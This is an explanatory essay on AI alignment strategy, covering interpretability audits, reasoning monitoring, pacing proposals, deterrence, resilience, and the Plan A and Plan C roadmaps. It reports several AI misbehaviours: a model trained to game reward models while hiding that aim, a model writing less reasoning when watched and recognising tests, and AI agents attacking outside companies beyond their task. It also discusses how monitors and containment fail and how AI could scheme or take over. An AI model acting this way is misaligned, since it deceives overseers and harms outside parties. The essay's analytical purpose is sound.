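A list of features shows which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. To work that out, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. Amodei's example is a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test this explanation by suppressing "Texas" partway through, which should stop the model from answering "Austin". By April 2025, Anthropic had traced a small number of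 circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

Knowing how a model arrives at the answer "Austin" is far from knowing whether the model is safe to release. Amodei acknowledged this gap and cited an experiment in which one group of researchers planted a problem in a model and other teams tried to find it.

Anthropic published that audit in March 2025. The researchers taught a model 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them identified the hidden aim. Those three had access to the model's internal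 workings and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

This result is encouraging for auditing, but it is less clear how much interpretability contributed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, which contained documents describing the quirks. If a model began scheming by accident, there might be no such documents. The experiment also involved only one planted problem. Three successes out of four show that different teams can find that problem, but Anthropic's target concerns the share of all problems that an audit would catch.

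Measuring the share of model problems that interpretability detects would take many audits. If auditors found 20 out of 20 independently planted problems, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. And researchers can only plant problems they have thought of. Detecting "most model problems" is also a weak standard, because a developer could meet the 2027 target but miss the worst problem and release a scheming model.

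Amodei identified another limit by comparing interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can measure performance accurately. If a company trains a model until its scan looks clean, the model may learn to produce clean scans while the problem remains. Repeatedly adjusting the training in response to scans leaks the same information into the model more slowly. A developer can therefore use the scan to decide whether to release a model, but the scan becomes less useful as a test each time the developer uses it to fix a model. This complicates Amodei's comparison with medicine, in which a doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug and scans again.

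### Progress on the target

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already published discouraging results when Amodei wrote his essay. In March 2025, it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless activations. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By the end of the year, it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that help with specific, measurable safety tasks.

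These results don't rule out the 2027 target. Sparse autoencoders might still help auditors find problems that nobody has thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. But detecting harmful intent should have been a fairly easy case. If a sparse autoencoder's features miss information that a simple probe can detect, an auditor can't assume that those features include everything important.

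In July 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of advance in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues started from a neuroscience theory that most of what a brain does, such as keeping the body upright, happens unconsciously, while a small part is available for describing, planning and reasoning. They looked for a similar division in Claude and reported finding a small set of representations in its middle layers that the model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian matrix, which records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

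If the finding holds up, it could make auditing much easier. Scheming seems to require deliberate planning, since a model has to recognize a test, work out what the examiners want to see and hold back what it would otherwise do. If such plans pass through a small workspace, auditors could concentrate on it instead of searching through a billion features. Apolo, a company that summarized the paper on its blog, says the workspace accounts for only a few percent of the variation in the model's activations. That small share can still matter a great deal, but a harmful tendency that works more like a habit than a plan might never show up in the workspace.

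Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired it, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they scrutinize the comparison with the brain. The 2027 target depends instead on whether auditors using the lens catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

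Anthropic has also begun to use interpretability in its release decisions. Before launching Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it suppressed internal representations linked to the model's awareness of being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. An examiner who only watched the model's behaviour could not have run that check. But readers of Anthropic's model cards and risk reports depend on the company's choices about what to disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei as admitting that, although these documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

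The audits as a whole look less impressive given that they missed misalignment severe enough for Claude models to attack outside companies. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei attributed incidents at the company partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, and he thinks people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. With the 2027 deadline approaching, such limited understanding is hard to reconcile with reliably detecting most of the models' problems, unless those problems happen to lie in the part that people understand.

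### Written reasoning becomes less readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has given developers an easier way than interpretability to see what the models are thinking. Developers can read the reasoning or have another AI system monitor it. Anthropic relied on this to catch cheating by its automated researchers. The written reasoning may not match what the model is actually computing, but its great advantage is that it is in words.

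This source of evidence is getting worse. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra where the model wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Around half the time, it could also tell that it was being tested. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

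Astra may have learned to be brief when it has an audience, so writing less doesn't prove that it had something to hide. In either case, a monitor has less to work with, and this happens exactly when the model knows about the monitor. The effect also makes interpretability more urgent but no easier. In 2025, a company whose scanner wasn't ready could fall back on reading the model's reasoning and watching how it behaved in tests, but both methods are now less reliable.

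### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had gone after a target unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet.

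He proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would have to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models.

Amodei thought that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and used it to advance alignment, they could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about misalignment from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria, but called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a reasonable argument that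 a year of research is more useful now than it was in 2023, though it doesn't establish how many years the research needs.

Ball calls the essay "a real reversal", and on the question of slowing down she is right. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies even within democracies could slow down to address risk, and compared trying to do so to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. But the incident that helped change his mind was one anybody could see from the outside.

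His view of the research changed less. In 2025, he already wanted to spend some of a one- or two-year lead on interpretability, so even then he was not counting on the research to finish unaided. He expected the extra time to come from keeping chips out of China, and in 2026 he wanted it to come from developers agreeing to go more slowly. The amount of time is about the same, but interpretability is now one of several uses for it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four that Amodei has in mind: better operations, alignment, interpretability, and more testing and evaluation. The 2026 proposal is best understood as a plan that expects research to succeed with some help, but no longer expects most of the progress to come from any single line of research.

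The help may not come. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Infobae points out that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let in outside evaluators, who can check its work but don't slow it down. An agreement with China would also be hard to verify. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors, modelled on the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

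In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believed developers could build AI safely, and said that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if competent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he similarly says he thinks the company is well suited to problems that are difficult but solvable with its methods. This roughly matches the middle scenario Anthropic described in 2023. An extra year or two would be very valuable in that scenario, but much less so if alignment is nearly impossible.

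Amodei's promise to stop therefore depends on Anthropic being able to recognize that it is in the worse scenario. In 2023, the company planned to assume that it might be in that scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In November 2026, Amodei described continuing unless Anthropic's beliefs changed. By then, the company's revised scaling policy had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. These positions are compatible if Anthropic thinks it now has enough evidence to rule out the worse scenario. Interpretability was supposed to be the best source of that evidence, but the research is not yet good enough to provide it.

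## Plans that treat alignment research as one safeguard among several

Two plans published in spring 2025 call for alignment research but would still offer some protection if it failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies mainly on governments threatening to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) relies mainly on making society harder to damage. Both plans depend less than Anthropic's on knowing how hard alignment will be.

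### What makes research a hedge

Alignment research is a hedge if a plan has other safeguards and the research is likely to work in some of the cases where they fail. The US government hedges this way in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for interpretability research as part of a strategy for winning the AI race.

How much a hedge is worth depends on when it fails. Suppose a company uses alignment training and also has a monitoring system that shuts down a misbehaving model. Each fails 20 percent of the time. The chance that both fail is

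$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{training fails}) \times P(\text{monitoring fails} \mid \text{training fails})$$

If a company's training and monitoring each fail 20 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, they fail together 4 percent of the time. If monitoring fails whenever training does, they fail together 20 percent of the time, and monitoring adds no protection.

Scheming could produce something close to the bad case. Say there is a 15 percent chance that the model is scheming, and a scheming model defeats both safeguards. If it isn't scheming, each safeguard fails about 6 percent of the time, independently of the other. Overall, each safeguard then fails about 20 percent of the time, and both fail together about 15 percent of the time. A company that had tested the safeguards only on models that weren't scheming would expect both to fail less than half a percent of the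 time.

This also means that a less reliable safeguard can be the better one to fund. A backup that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of training, lowers the risk that both fail to 6 percent, while a backup that fails 10 percent of the time, but only when training has also failed, lowers it to 10 percent.

### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They begin with how governments would react if a rival came close to building superintelligence. Other states would have a strong reason to stop the project, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of the superintelligence and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

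The threats would escalate, starting with spies watching a rival's project. Hackers or insiders might then quietly spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems could follow, and finally missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is much easier than protection. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still tamper with it. They therefore expect that China would act before the United States could finish a national sprint of the kind Aschenbrenner described in *Situational Awareness*, and they reject that plan.

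Terrorists are harder to deter, so the plan also includes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies would protect their models from theft and block dangerous requests. The remaining part is competitiveness, which includes making chips domestically rather than relying on Taiwan, securing a supply of drones, and imposing legal duties on AI agents.

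Alignment research has a limited role in all this. Hendrycks and colleagues match each national security threat with a response, and their response to losing control of fully automated AI research is deterrence. They think that if people ran such research at full speed, they would probably lose control even with the best existing safeguards. They also doubt that researchers could solve this problem once and for all. They compare it to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, which takes continual correction. They do ask researchers for several things:

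- Better control of individual models, by rewarding good outputs and by adjusting the internal representations behind them. They consider today's methods reasonable but imperfect.
- Work on safety properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable, such as resistance to deliberate attacks.
- Layers of protection for automated AI research, including isolation from outside networks, monitoring for deception, and human review. They expect AI systems to do some of the work of upgrading these protections.

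They propose tracking the share of computing power that goes to upgrading safeguards, but don't say what it should be. They also don't set a budget or deadline for alignment research.

A deadline matters less while deterrence holds, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the stand-off to last indefinitely. They hope that states will eventually supervise a slow, joint effort to build superintelligence through automated research, with very little tolerance for risk. Their benchmark comes from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If safeguards each failed 20 percent of the time and failed independently, it would take eight of them to get below Compton's limit. If they all shared a weakness that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating them all, adding more safeguards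 could not meet the limit. Alignment research is therefore a hedge during the stand-off, but the joint project could not safely go ahead without it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising strategy, but one that would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. The paper also warns of military escalation if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, because states could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

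Deterrence and alignment could also fail together. Deterrence is most likely to fail when a government hides its project or rushes to finish before anyone can respond. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make developers neglect safeguards. A government that had just evaded its rivals' sabotage would probably spend little time on alignment research, even if good methods were available.

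### Resilience as the main defence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and customers have to reorganize their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, and that people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of preparations for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

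Their argument that safety can't be built into a model alone is mainly about misuse. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into giving up a password. The criminal asks a model to summarize the employee's public posts and, in a separate request, to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and a marketing department might make both. The requests are connected only in the criminal's own software, so a model strict enough to refuse them would also refuse the marketing department.

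A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, to help it infer the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the basic computer security rule of giving each system access only to what it needs, and that it exposes private data to theft. They would put the main defences where attacks reach their targets, using email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They say they are "not against model alignment", which has reduced harmful outputs, helped companies sell language models, and hindered casual attackers.

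They draw the same conclusion about misalignment, but the phishing argument doesn't apply there because a scheming model knows what it is trying to do, so it isn't missing context. They rely instead on how organizations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that, to help detect it, examiners can look inside a model and use other AI systems.

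This is convincing for systems that misbehave openly, but much less so for a model that behaves well until it gains more power, particularly while interpretability remains too weak to expose it. Anthropic's models also attacked outside companies during testing, so serious harm can occur before an organization decides how far to trust a system. But stronger defences at those companies could have helped whether the cause was misalignment, a careless test or a human hacker. This is the main attraction of resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor define broadly as the capacity to deal with harm.

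Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Until research does the same for misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether or not the risk is real, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

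Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals are riskier. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders if AI is normal technology, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, although nobody can take back a released model. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation because it concentrates AI in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if one of them fails. The plans conflict on this point, so a government could not get the full benefit of both by adopting all their safeguards.

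Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the two worldviews is unlikely to work for most policies, but they consider it healthy in research funding. They want more research on how criminals actually use AI, since the existing incident database depends on news reports. They would also support reviews of the evidence and joint studies by researchers who disagree. They see a use for interpretability and for training methods that are less likely to produce systems that exploit badly specified goals.

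They also set a lower standard for success. They say alignment looks unsolved when people judge it by whether it can guarantee that a superintelligence will share human values, but they think technical safety research has already produced an abundance of ideas for making accidents less likely.

Resilience has since become a more common part of research and policy agendas. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists it as a research priority alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be at the core of national AI strategy.

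### Do alignment methods fail together?

Alignment research can itself be a collection of safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they use several layers of protection because no single method is dependable enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the layers would fail under the same conditions. They calculated that ten independent methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as a single method that fails 1 percent of the time.

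Dung and Mai selected seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. Four of the methods have come up already: human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training (in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one) and debate. The others are:

- representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own;
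- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and then uses their combined work to train a stronger one.

They assessed the combinations using published research and their own reasoning. In the table, "yes" means they thought the condition could defeat the method. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas.

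| Method | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Work as hard to judge as to do | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
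| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheap training methods at the top share five weaknesses, so using all three would give a company little more protection than using one. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study that gives this some experimental support. Researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and several standard training methods together failed to remove it.

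Debate and representation engineering look like a much better pair because the only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalization. Every method except Scientist AI has that weakness, so Dung and Mai make generalization a research priority. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since companies in a race are unlikely to pay for a method that makes their models less capable. They would often fund a less reliable method ahead of a more reliable one if its failures overlapped less with those of other methods.

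These results are tentative, as Dung and Mai acknowledge. The answers in the table are judgments and don't estimate how likely each failure is. Two methods with the same weakness might still fail at different times. Some of the judgments are also inconsistent. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. That would raise its weaknesses from two to four, and they call it promising partly because it has so few.

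The study also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance. It describes these as promising additions because they differ so much from training methods, but it does not estimate how often deterrence or resilience would fail at the same time as alignment.

### Too little, or a distraction

People who think misalignment is likely may find these plans inadequate. An ordinary accident gets past every safeguard only by bad luck, but a capable scheming system could look for a way through all of them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The post accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption, and its author thinks their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

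The journalist Derek Thompson made a related objection. He agreed that AI's economic effects had been gradual but argued that its unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption, but argued that restricting models would gain at most a few months because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They also noted that programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and that defenders made good use of them. Their reply addresses misuse but doesn't explain how society would cope with a capable model working against its own developer.

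Hendrycks and colleagues accept that losing control could kill everyone, but they think demanding airtight guarantees may be hopeless. They also think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. They propose using the threat of force to prevent the most dangerous research while safeguards are weak.

The opposite complaint is that preparing for misalignment wastes effort if it never becomes a serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They respond to the complaint by asking for additional research on neglected questions rather than an end to existing work. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that most of their measures would be useful anyway. Tracking chips and protecting models from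 theft would hinder terrorists even if no AI system ever schemed.

A more immediate problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that much of the resilience they recommend doesn't exist yet. In their May 2026 essay, they say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks and admit the government's efforts have been underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the president, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Until somebody builds these defences, they can't reduce the chance of disaster below the chance that alignment fails, such as 20 percent.

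## Plan A, a slowdown that gives research time to finish

If other safeguards aren't ready, developers can still make alignment less likely to fail by giving researchers more time to work on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might arrange this. *AI 2040* forecasts that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and its recommended course, Plan A, delays it to 2040.

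Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the project. According to Lawfare, he and his co-authors test a policy by working out in detail what would happen if governments adopted it, a method they call "scenario scrutiny". In this scenario the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

### The deal and the decade it buys

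Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't a named author, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries don't trust each other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They find existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of data centres, then move nearly all of these chips to sites that both countries inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. China might agree because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

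AI companies keep training more capable models in the early 2030s, but under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it, when the best systems are about as capable as top human experts. Plan A sets the limit there on the view that people could still contain such systems, even if some were misaligned, by using secure data centres, constant monitoring and repeated attempts to break the defences. It doesn't expect containment to work on a superintelligence.

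Kokotajlo described the next stages of the research in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. With containment in place, researchers use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. They put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and the systems then try to develop successors whose safety people can understand thoroughly or even prove.

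Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. Each year they would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking, about a hundred million times what the field's thousand or so full-time technical researchers did in 2025. Experiments and human checking wouldn't speed up nearly as much, so the ratio is a poor predictor of how quickly they would solve alignment. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that such a workforce could do it in a few years, but he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers.

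Plan A depends on automated alignment research as heavily as OpenAI's 2023 plan did, but nobody has to approve the next model to stay ahead. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a slowdown of a few months wouldn't be enough. A misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't count on noticing a failure and fixing it. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different architecture. An aligned system may also take longer to train than an unsafe one.

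In the scenario, handoff comes around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are fully aligned. The systems get the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, but Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the story. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of the next step, he would give them that long.

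One reader told the AI Futures Project that he couldn't take seriously a world with millions of human-level AIs in which people still had a choice about handing over power. An author replied that the scenario assumes that containment works up to the level of top human experts and that alignment then takes a couple of years. If alignment takes longer, the pause lasts longer. If containment fails below the expert level, the pause has to start at whatever level containment can handle, where the AIs would be less useful as researchers and the work would probably take longer.

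### Why not go even more slowly

Alexander's main worry about waiting is that the deal will collapse. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. One of Plan A's authors estimated about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or degrade significantly before 2040, in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

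If the deal starts in 2030 and is equally likely to fail in any year, a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years means an annual failure rate of about 7 percent. At that rate, its chance of lasting 25 years would be about 18 percent. The real rate might fall as the two governments got used to the arrangement, or rise as AI became more valuable. But anyone proposing a much longer pause needs a reason to think the rate would be lower.

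Hidden chips are another danger. The authors estimate that inspectors could find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips, which a government might use for a secret project. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. When a reader asked why it would take so long, given that the open race had been only about a year from superintelligence, an author answered that the secret project in the scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has about 200 million in early 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The authors' best guess is that a secret project has about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

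The deal also becomes harder to enforce over time. As chips and algorithms improve, a system that once needed a data centre the size of a city might need only a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't monitor every site of that size. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to other disasters that AI might help prevent, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks that, on this consideration alone, a delay could last decades but not centuries.

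A pause also lets computing power build up, so a renewed race would go faster than the original one. *AI 2040* therefore proposes making new data centres easy to destroy. The United States and China could each hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack on an empty building would be less likely to start a world war. This resembles the deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks complained in the discussion of the paper that it hadn't cited their plan, and one of its authors promised to add a footnote.

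Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent if governments adopt Plan A. That is surprisingly low given the 50 percent chance that the deal fails. Even if every catastrophe followed a failed deal, only about 30 percent of failures would end in catastrophe, yet Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in today's race. The estimates are consistent only if a failed deal usually leaves the world much safer than it is now. That might happen if many of the failures were mild or if researchers had learned a great deal by then.

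### A roadmap for a company with a small lead

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Two of them, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, also wrote an alignment roadmap for the harsher Plan C, in which a careful company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they still lean towards going ahead.

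The letters A to E rank situations by how much effort goes into safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated a takeover risk of 7 percent under his version of Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, where almost nobody is trying to make AI safe.

Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than a finished product. They say outright that it doesn't ensure a high degree of safety and that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". They recommend it as a way to use limited time and money, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. It has four phases:

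1. **Preparation.** This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI systems at least triple the effective labour going into AI research and development, or can do nearly all of what a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Before then, Greenblatt and Larsen think the systems are too weak to threaten human survival directly or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation.** Scheming becomes a serious concern, but the systems also become very useful. The company contains them while getting as much safety work out of them as it can.
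3. **Pause.** The company stops making its systems more capable in general. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and improving the particular skills they need for safety work.
4. **After handoff.** The AI systems align their own successors, deal with competitors and make the strategic decisions.

The pause starts at a threshold that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, for minimum handoff. A system reaches it when it is capable enough overall for a handoff if it were also aligned. It must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. A scheming system could therefore reach the threshold, and the company would have to detect the scheming during the pause.

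### What a month of lead is worth

A company that paused earlier would have weaker systems to help with the research, so each month of its lead would buy less. One of the roadmap's estimates puts this into numbers. If AI systems multiply labour for AI research by $r$, they multiply labour for safety research by about

$$s = r^{0.6}$$

The exponent is below one because safety work is harder to check and researchers are more confused about it. The table applies the formula to an illustrative six-month pause.

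| AI research labour multiplied by | Safety research labour multiplied by | Six months would be worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1 year and 4 months |
| 15 | 5.1 | 2 years and 6 months |
| 100 | 15.8 | 8 years |

The roadmap applies the formula to the first part of the climb, when the multiplier for AI research is between 3 and 15, and estimates that safety research goes about three times faster on average over that period. Larsen's rough range for the multiplier at the pause threshold is much wider, from 5 to 100. Above 15, the roadmap predicts that safety research will fall further behind, so the last row is optimistic.

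None of the rows account for the need for people to understand the results. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the limiting factor around the time of the pause. Smarter systems wouldn't help much then, because the company would have to hold them back until people could confirm that the research was right. This is one of Greenblatt and Larsen's reasons for not pushing past the threshold before handoff.

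Greenblatt and Larsen allow for exceptions. A company with a lead long enough for two pauses could take the first one early. A company that doubted it could contain systems at the threshold level might also stop sooner, but they think the overall risk is probably lower if it accepts some danger of losing control at this stage and saves the time for making handoff safe. Slowing down early might also make sense if China's progress depended mostly on stolen American models, because China would then slow down too and the company would lose little of its lead. A company that already had a reliable way to prevent scheming in more capable systems might go further before stopping.

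### Spending the lead

The company can't use its whole lead on the pause, because after handoff the AI systems will need some of it to align their successors carefully while competitors are still racing. A company ten months ahead might use eight months for the pause and keep two, though Greenblatt and Larsen give no fixed split. The pause should be longer if there are signs of scheming and shorter if a rival is catching up.

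Some of the AI labour should go into getting more time. It could produce, for instance, better tools for verifying an international agreement or demonstrations that convince governments the danger is real. If this worked well enough, the company might help bring about something closer to Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss military research that might hold back rivals, but recognize that this could go very badly if the AI systems seized the weapons.

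During the pause, researchers have to produce AI systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better on all three counts. They first have to deal with scheming, because a scheming system would make any test of its behaviour unreliable. Greenblatt and Larsen think that if this succeeds, the remaining work is much closer to ordinary machine learning. Researchers would build accurate tests, train against some of them, and hold others back to see whether the improvement carries over.

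To study scheming, researchers can look for models that scheme without being trained to, train a model to act like a schemer, or study behavior with a similar structure. In one experiment, a model expressed conservative opinions only when it was confident that the user was conservative. This isn't scheming, but it also appears only under certain conditions, and researchers can test whether their methods remove it. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that half the value of this research will come from natural schemers, a third from such analogies and a sixth from models trained to scheme. The research helps only if its results carry over to the company's actual system.

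If the company finds that its methods don't work, or work too slowly, it could turn to techniques that researchers have strong reasons to trust in advance. The most promising candidate is keeping a model's reasoning readable enough that the model can't scheme unnoticed. It would be worse if a method failed while everyone believed it had succeeded. Greenblatt and Larsen have no way to adjust the plan for that, and can only hope that containment or the separate work on scheming catches the problem.

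If the company catches a model scheming, they want it to tell the public, reconsider how it uses its models and push for Plan A. They also want it to prepare in case governments aren't persuaded and the company keeps deploying models that are probably scheming. That grim possibility makes their remark about the most likely outcome easier to understand.

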